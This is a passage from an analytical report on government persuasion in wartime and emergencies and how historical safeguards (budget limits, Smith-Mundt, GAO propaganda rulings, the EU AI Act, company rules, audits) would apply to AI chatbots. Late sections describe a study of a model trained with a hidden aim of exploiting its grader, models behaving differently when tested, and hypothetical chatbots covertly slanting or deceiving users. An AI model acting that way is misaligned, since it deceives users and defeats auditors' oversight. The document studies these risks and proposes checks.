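Planners had some reason to prepare for disorder. Nobody knew how bad the pandemic would be, and they had to consider prison riots and looting as well as mass illness. But General Jonathan Vance, the head of the armed forces, learned of the plan on 19 April and ordered a halt the next day.

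That December, Vance asked a retired general, Daniel Gosselin, to investigate. *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques* (Pugliese, 2021) reports that, according to Gosselin's inquiry, the federal government had not requested the campaign, the cabinet had not authorised it, and commanders had believed they did not need approval from above. Gosselin concluded that the idea came from more than a few enthusiastic specialists, because people at many levels of the headquarters saw the pandemic as a "unique opportunity" to try such techniques. The headquarters' chief of staff had called it "a learning opportunity for all of us".

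Boudreau, a retired military public affairs officer, partly disagrees. Gosselin thought the staff had interpreted a 2018 policy too loosely, but Boudreau thinks they followed it and that it was badly written. If he is right, more of the blame belongs to the leaders who approved the policy.

It is also unclear how much of the plan was carried out. According to Boudreau, the inquiry found no evidence of unsanctioned activities. But in June 2021 the acting head of the armed forces and the defence department's top civil servant wrote that the military had conducted information operations on a domestic mission without their offices' explicit authority. Neither account shows that the plan changed any Canadian's behaviour.

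*How Canadian military members violated intelligence-gathering rules during COVID-19* (Burke, 2026) describes an internal review that the defence department released more than four years after it was requested. The review found that three units had broken the rules on gathering intelligence. One team, with no background in intelligence, searched Twitter, Reddit and Facebook for Canadians' opinions about the military's work, using home computers because there were not enough official laptops. It also monitored the Black Lives Matter movement. Commanders had some reason to want warning of protests near military sites, but the review found that parts of the team's work went beyond what the mission needed.

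The goal was cooperative and easy to defend in public, since ministers were already asking people to follow the health rules. The method was much harder to defend, and it was abandoned after Vance's advisers questioned whether it was legal or ethical. No elected official had chosen it. The plan also treated civil disobedience, an open form of refusal, as something to prevent, and it defined a threat so broadly that almost anything that might hinder the mission could count as one. Without the messages, nobody can tell whether they would have appealed to people's reasoning.

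Legal authority would not have settled the question of legitimacy either. Bronskill (2026) reports in *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities* that the Canadian military has legal authority to collect public posts for intelligence, but the country's intelligence watchdog found the military's privacy protections inadequate.

The plan was partly intended to counter misinformation, but its disclosure gave people who spread misinformation a true story to use. VICE's *Conspiracy theorists are salivating over a Canadian military psy op report* describes people citing the plan as proof that the government had conspired about COVID-19. Many of them probably believed that already, and no one has measured whether the story made anyone less willing to follow the health rules.

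### AI that informs or mediates

A government could also use AI without deciding in advance what people should conclude. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who talked to a chatbot gained about as much political knowledge as people who searched the internet. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had an AI model read the opinions of small groups in Britain and draft statements that each group as a whole might accept. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

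Participants in this kind of mediation decide the answer, but somebody still chooses the question. A ministry could invite citizens to discuss how to share out fuel without asking whether they supported the war that made it scarce.

A model can change people's opinions even when nobody has told it to persuade, so a government needs some way to judge its influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing that influence with the effect of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The comparison is attractive because people who disagree about the right policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change one's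 mind.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This pattern was unlikely to be due to chance, and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated GPT-5 much less favourably than DeepSeek.

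The chatbot conversations, however, left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican almost unchanged, whereas deliberation had narrowed it by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. For a government that wants national unity, private conversations with a chatbot may not replace meetings between people who disagree.

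The benchmark can help reveal a slanted model. If an assistant moved people's views strongly in the opposite direction from those of informed citizens, someone should find out why. The cause might be innocent, since the model could have better information than the poll's participants had. The polls are not free of bias either, because their organisers choose the experts and briefing material.

A good score proves much less. A ministry could give a chatbot the published poll results and tell it to push every user in the same direction with invented statistics. The chatbot could then match the polls closely while deceiving its users. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar changes in opinion may come from very different processes, and they do not want developers to train models to match the polls. An overall score can also hide a slant on a single subject. A government seeking support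 for a war could alter the answers about the war and leave those on taxes and energy unchanged.

Comparing a chatbot's advice with a deliberative poll is least useful in an emergency, when governments are most tempted to steer. The researchers excluded immigration and many other issues because the relevant information had changed in the few years since the last poll. At the start of a pandemic or a war, it can change within days. An official who wanted to check a chatbot's advice on lockdowns in April 2020 would have had no such poll to use.

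## Which safeguards restrained wartime persuasion, and which would restrain AI?

The US Congress restrained wartime persuasion mainly by controlling the budget for it. In July 1943, a year after Roosevelt created the Office of War Information, Congress cut most of the funding for the Office's work at home but kept paying for its work abroad.

### The 1943 cut

The U.S. Congress's *National War Agencies Appropriation Act, 1944* (1943) gave the Office $33.2 million. No more than $2.75 million of that, about 8 per cent, could go to the domestic branch, and the Act listed the bureaus that could spend it, allowing the film bureau $50,000. (David Culbert's introduction to Culbert and Mitchell's *A Guide to the Microfilm Edition of Information Control and Propaganda* (1986) mistakes this $50,000 for the annual budget of the Office's whole domestic operation.) Congress also banned the Office from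 producing pamphlets for the American public with money from "this or any other appropriation", and let no other source top up its budget.

According to *Informing the Public*, a chapter in a history of the government's war administration, four publications angered members of Congress: a tract on inflation, a guide to taxes, *Negroes and the War*, and a cartoon life of Roosevelt that the Office distributed only abroad. Officials admitted a mistake only over the inflation tract, though the Office's director, Elmer Davis, conceded in a letter that *Negroes and the War* had gone out without approval from "the higher authorities".

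Congress had motives besides protecting the public from propaganda. Some members thought the Office's real job was to get Roosevelt re-elected, and southerners objected to a pamphlet that treated Black Americans as equals. The House voted to abolish the domestic branch as a "warning gesture", then let the Senate restore it in reduced form.

The cut stopped the Office of War Information from making posters, pamphlets and documentaries for Americans, but the agency still planned campaigns for other agencies and private media to carry out. Other agencies also took over much of the persuasion. The Office of Price Administration, which ran rationing and price controls, greatly expanded its publicity. Kate Smith's bond marathon, part of a Treasury drive, took place ten weeks after Roosevelt signed the Act.

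Limits on spending are also weaker when the government can describe the work as military. In 1945 the House cut the Office's appropriation from $42 million to $18 million. Time reported that President Truman and Generals Marshall and Eisenhower all defended the Office, and that Truman argued the war was far from over.

A budget limit would restrain chatbots much less than it restrained pamphlets, which needed paper, printers and postage. If a conversation costs 5 cents, $2.75 million would pay for 55 million conversations. An effective law would therefore have to limit what agencies do, as the pamphlet ban did, as well as what they spend. It would also have to cover every agency and contractor, or the work would move to those it left out, as it did in 1943.

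Americans for Responsible Innovation propose a rule of this kind for monitoring. Congress would prohibit any police agency that receives federal money from using or buying AI to analyse sentiment across a whole population's posts. The rule would cover many local forces, because they receive federal grants. But a health or education department could still buy the same software.

### The writers who resigned

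Three months before the cut, 14 writers resigned from the Office and told the press why. *Writers on Strike* (1943), a report in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age, quotes their complaint that the Office was now run by "high-pressure promoters" who preferred "slick salesmanship to honest information". The writers said they still trusted Davis. Culbert gives them another motive, saying they were liberals who resented the Office's failure to take control of government information policy.

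Davis wrote in his final report that anyone working for the government had to tell the truth "as the President and the Secretary of State see it", and that a writer who found this intolerable had to leave. He had a point, since an agency can't run a campaign if each writer follows a separate policy. But his rule also removed the people most likely to object to a misleading campaign.

Through the resignations, insiders warned the public, but the Office did not become more honest. The promoters stayed, and opponents in Congress used the quarrel as another reason to attack the domestic branch. The ban on pamphlets then ended the detailed writing that the group had wanted to do.

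An office that writes with a language model needs fewer writers, so fewer people will know enough to object. A model can refuse a request, but officials can turn to another model, as the Chinese operators apparently did when ChatGPT would not help them. The nearest substitute for the missing objectors would be legal protection for remaining staff and contractors who report a covert campaign, along with a record of the instructions they could cite.

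### What the closures left behind

Congress abruptly ended the authority of the Committee on Public Information on 30 June 1919. Many members suspected that the Wilson administration meant to keep using the Committee's wartime methods in peacetime. For weeks nobody had the power to rent a building or employ a clerk, even to finish the accounts. In August Wilson handed the remaining work to another wartime body, the Council of National Defense. The National Archives describes the Council only as the Committee's liquidator, and no agency took over the Committee's campaigns at home.

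The Office of War Information closed in September 1945, but parts of it survived. According to Culbert and Mitchell, its overseas branch went to the State Department and part of its domestic branch went to the Bureau of the Budget.

Closing the wartime office did not prevent another department from polling Americans. The State Department secretly paid the National Opinion Research Center to study American opinion and used the results to lobby Congress. The payments seem to have been illegal, and a House subcommittee held six days of hearings on them, published as the House Committee on Government Operations' *State Department public opinion polls* (1957).

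Britain closed the Ministry of Information but kept much of what it did. According to the Ministry of Information history, the Ministry's senior official, Cyril Radcliffe, had expected departments to keep large publicity staffs. Prime Minister Clement Attlee told the Commons that information services had "an important and permanent part in the machinery of government" (Hansard, 1945). Each minister would be responsible for their department's publicity, and a new Central Office of Information would provide specialists and produce material. The Office opened in 1946 and lasted until 2012.

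Attlee had respectable reasons for creating the new office. People needed to know about the many government decisions that affected their daily lives, and giving every department its own film unit would have been wasteful. But while MPs had known whom to blame for the Silent Column under the Ministry, Attlee could not yet tell them which minister would answer for the new office. An MP was still asking two years later. Hansard (1948) shows that one minister supervised the machinery, others answered for its money, and each department remained responsible for its own policy.

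The closures did end some activities, such as Home Intelligence's weekly reports, which had stopped before the war was over and which no department revived. But a closing date restrains an AI system only if the law specifies what happens to the model and its data. A ministry in 1946 had to transfer people, cameras and filing cabinets, whereas a successor today could copy a trained model and a database of citizens' opinions in hours. The law would need to name who receives the model and require officials to delete any personal profiles and keep the record of how they used the model.

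### Keeping foreign propaganda abroad

The United States tried to protect its citizens from propaganda by restricting the audience. The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 authorised information programmes for people in other countries. At first the press and members of Congress could ask to see the material, but the government could not distribute it at home.

That distinction broke down when Senator James Buckley wanted to show constituents a film by the US Information Agency, which by then ran the programmes. Senator William Fulbright objected, but the attorney general sided with Buckley. MountainRunner's *Background on the Smith-Mundt "Firewall"* describes how Fulbright then persuaded Congress to tighten the law in 1972, so that Americans could receive such material only if Congress expressly allowed it. In 1985 Senator Edward Zorinsky, who was investigating the agency for nepotism, set out to close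 the remaining loopholes with an amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Public Diplomacy* treats this amendment and the 1948 Act as additions to the broader ban on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda".

The stricter law also made it harder for Americans to check what their government was telling foreigners. Congress passed an amendment relaxing it in 2012. Since 2 July 2013, the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America, has been able to supply its programmes in broadcast quality to anyone in the United States who asks, according to the agency's *Facts About Smith-Mundt Modernization*.

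The amendment did not legalise propaganda aimed at Americans, although critics often say it did. The agency's guidelines, USAGM (2019), quote the surviving rule that no funds "shall be used to influence public opinion in the United States" and tell staff to avoid even the appearance of seeking an American audience. The rule has not always worked. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which the agency funds, had aimed Facebook advertisements at people in the United States.

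A larger gap is that the law covers so few agencies. As introduced, the U.S. Congress's *Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2012* (2012) applied only to the State Department and the board that then ran the broadcasters, which left out agencies such as the Pentagon and the Treasury.

The internet has also made it harder to separate foreign audiences from domestic ones. A government chatbot built for foreigners can talk to anyone who finds it, and propaganda published abroad can enter the training data of models used at home, much as Chinese state media spread through the web text that Waight and colleagues studied. An AI version of Smith-Mundt would have to cover every agency, and its limits would have to depend on who actually uses a system. It should also let citizens read what the system tells foreigners, a kind of access that the 1972 law made difficult.

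### The ban on "publicity or propaganda"

Since 1951, American spending laws have prohibited agencies from using public money for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, interprets this as a ban on self-promotion, party politics and covert propaganda. It considers a message covert propaganda if the audience cannot tell that the government produced it.

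In 2004 the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, sent television stations ready-made news reports about a new drug benefit. A narrator signed off with "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting", but Ryan worked for a contractor, not a news organisation. At least 40 stations used some of the material. Unlike the stations, viewers did not know who had supplied it. In May 2004 the GAO ruled that the agency had broken the law, and in January 2005 it reached the same conclusion about anti-drug videos from a White House office.

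The Justice Department disagreed, arguing that the ban covered hidden advocacy but not factual reports whose source was hidden. The administration told agencies to follow that interpretation. The GAO could publish its opinion and report to Congress but could not compel an agency to obey. Congress settled this part of the dispute in May 2005 by requiring any ready-made news story from an agency to identify its source within the text or audio, so that leaving out a covering note would not hide the source.

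Social media produced a similar problem. In September 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was promoting a proposed rule on which waters federal law protects. It asked people to sign up with Thunderclap, a service that posted the same message from all its supporters' accounts at once. The message began "Clean water is important to me" and did not say that the EPA had written it. About 980 people signed up, and the message could have reached 1.8 million others.

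The EPA replied that it had been open with the people who signed up. In December 2015 the GAO decided that this was not enough, because the message was covert propaganda to everyone else who read it. By then 15 months had passed and the rule was already final. The GAO also found that the EPA had broken a separate ban on lobbying by linking to outside groups' appeals to contact Congress.

The most useful principle for AI in these rulings is that the person who receives a message must be able to see who is behind it. Under a weaker rule, an agency could disclose its role only to the company that runs a chatbot, as the Medicare agency did with television stations. The disclosure needs to appear in the conversation, and again in any text the chatbot writes for the user to post.

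The Justice Department's exemption for facts would be a serious loophole, because a covert government chatbot could change people's minds with accurate claims that favor one side, without recommending anything.

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act restricts manipulation by both private companies and public authorities. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique is meant to substantially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

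Two invented examples show how much depends on the last condition:

| Condition | Chatbot that hides its aim of promoting vaccination | Chatbot that invents a banking crisis so that pensioners lend their savings to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive technique | Probably | Yes |
| Impairs an informed decision | Unclear if its facts are accurate | Yes |
| Changes the decision | For some users | For some users |
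| Significant harm is likely | No, if the vaccine is suitable for them | Yes, if they may need the money |
| Probable result | Allowed | Banned |

The harm condition keeps the law from banning every misleading advertisement. But a government can also use it to easily defend covert persuasion for a cooperative goal, since officials will usually believe that their campaign prevents harm. The Act has no separate test of who chose the goal.

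It can also be hard to prove that a chatbot changed a decision. Suppose 45 per cent of its users support a policy, against 40 per cent of a control group. The system has changed some minds, but nobody can tell which supporters would have opposed the policy without it. The Act allows for effects on a group, which should help, but a regulator would still need a control group or something close to one.

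Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. EU governments wanted to keep these matters under national control, and an army has legitimate reasons to deceive an enemy. But the exclusion removes the Act's protection in the circumstances where wartime governments most wanted to manage opinion. A defence ministry could argue that the Act does not cover a system it uses to keep up national resolve, even though the Act would cover a health ministry's chatbot.

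Companies that break the manipulation ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its own public authorities. Amendments negotiated in 2026 leave the ban in place but postpone the rules for many "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Those systems include AI intended to influence how people vote.

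### Company rules and the Pentagon

AI companies also set their own limits. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned influence operations on behalf of states. These rules do not apply to anyone who runs a free model independently, as the Chinese operators did.

The larger companies also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for and the steps they will take if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, included persuasion, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. OpenAI dropped the category from the April 2025 version and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

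The change matters because a framework can require safeguards before a model is released, whereas a company can enforce a usage rule only after it notices someone breaking it. OpenAI's approach makes some sense because the danger depends heavily on who uses a model and how many people they can reach. But a company that no longer has to test for persuasion may not notice how quickly its models are becoming more persuasive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage AI risks remained voluntary.

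A company's rules are weakest when its customer is its own government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond those in law and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

Government officials argued that the law already limits surveillance and that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how to use military tools within the law. They also argued that a company able to alter its model could interfere with an operation. Anthropic's employees are not accountable to voters, and a different company might use the same power to impose limits that most citizens would dislike.

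On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to a November 2026 summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

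Although the dispute was about surveillance, a company that refused to help steer opinion could face the same pressure. Companies could refuse more easily if a statute set the limit, because the government could not then avoid it by changing suppliers. If the Pentagon has reason to worry, on security grounds, about who can alter a model, then citizens also have reason to worry about using one that their government can alter.

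### Which checks have evidence behind them?

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do has the strongest evidence of any technical or institutional check on AI persuasion. In randomised experiments by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by Orchinik and Rand, showing people the chatbot's instructions or giving them a short warning roughly halved its effect. Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies also has experimental support, since it removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, but a government could get round the limits by repeating the conversation.

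Labels that only identify a message as AI-written have been disappointing. In an experiment that Isabel Gallegos and colleagues reported in 2025, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments for policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label naming an AI as the author, some saw a label naming a human expert, and others saw no label. The arguments moved opinion by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were. The AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did not help either.

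Naming the government as the source may work better. Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross tested YouTube's labels for state-funded channels in 2020, using a video from the Russian broadcaster RT, and found that a label could counteract the video's misinformation if people noticed the label. Americans may be more suspicious of Russia's government than of their own, so the result may not apply to a domestic health campaign. But naming the government fits the GAO's rule better than an "AI" label does, and it tells people whose argument they are hearing, which matters more than what software wrote it.

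Publishing a chatbot's standing instructions would let journalists look for slant without waiting for an official to disclose it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them. Ball and Hackemann instead count the episode as a case of an owner using a model to promote a political agenda.

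Publishing a model's instructions reveals only one source of slant. Ball and Hackemann explain that a developer can also filter the text a model learns from, or reward particular answers in later training. Changing the instructions is the easiest method and needs little computing power, so publication covers the method a government department would be most likely to try first. But a developer working for a determined state could leave the instructions blank and slant the training instead.

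Finding that kind of slant requires an independent audit, and the best evidence for audits comes from an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025. They trained a model to have the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The experiment covered only one model with one planted aim, but it suggests that auditors need much more access than a public website gives them.

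Suppose a chatbot slants its answers only when somebody mentions the war, which happens in one conversation in 500. An auditor who reads 500 conversations chosen at random has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one slanted answer (1 − (499/500)^500), and needs to read about 1,500 for a 95 per cent chance. An auditor who suspects that the chatbot is slanted about the war can ask about it directly, and one who can read the instructions or training records might find the slant in an afternoon.

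Auditors of AI face a further difficulty that wartime inspectors did not. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use, so a model might give balanced answers only to the auditor. Auditors should examine a sample of real conversations, with names removed, as well as the answers to their own questions.

Researchers and auditors would also need legal protection. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, proposes protecting them from lawsuits, threats and prosecution. It also calls on governments to refuse to buy politically filtered models, restrict exports of technology for shaping opinion, and make developers disclose hidden filters. Those proposals suit a democracy that wants to avoid copying China, but a government that wanted a slanted model would have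 little reason to adopt them.

The evidence for keeping measurement separate from messaging is only historical. Home Intelligence could criticise the Ministry's campaigns because it did not run them, while the American command in Vietnam had a stake in the enemy figures it compiled. Post-war Britain did not fully separate the two. The National Archives (UK) records that the wartime Social Survey became a division of the Central Office of Information, which produced government publicity, in 1946. It became a separate department only in 1967.

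One of its early jobs, according to Hansard (1946), was to measure the effect of the Road Safety Campaign. Its staff were judging work that their own organisation existed to support, though nothing suggests that they falsified the results. A separate office would not solve every problem. Hansard (1949) records an MP saying that many people still regarded the interviewers as "a species of snooper" and would answer cautiously, and a Treasury minister said he supposed this was right.

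For AI, separation would mean that one agency ran a persuasive chatbot and another office, with its own budget and a different minister, decided whether it had worked. That office would choose the control group and collect the results. It should not use the chatbot's model to sort the answers, because a slant in the model could then affect both the persuasion and the measurement.

Nobody has tested whether logs open to a legislature restrain officials, so this safeguard has the least evidence behind it. One precedent was Duff Cooper's offer, after the "snoopers" row, to let MPs read the Social Survey's reports. The United States later made a firmer arrangement for the US Information Agency's polls in other countries. According to a State Department record, the agency's director, Edward R. Murrow, worked out the rules with two congressmen in 1963. Polls marked "Confidential" would become public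 after two years and those marked "Limited Official Use" after one, unless national security still required secrecy. The agency also had a policy against selective release, which kept officials from publishing only the flattering findings.

A similar rule for a government chatbot could require a dated copy of every set of instructions, the model version, the number of users and the results of any test of the chatbot's effect. A legislative committee could see these records immediately, and the public could see them after a fixed delay. The dates would be especially useful because researchers could compare opinion before and after a change in the instructions, among people who used the chatbot and people who did not.

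The log should omit names, because a full record of what each citizen told a government chatbot about a war would be a file on that citizen's opinions.
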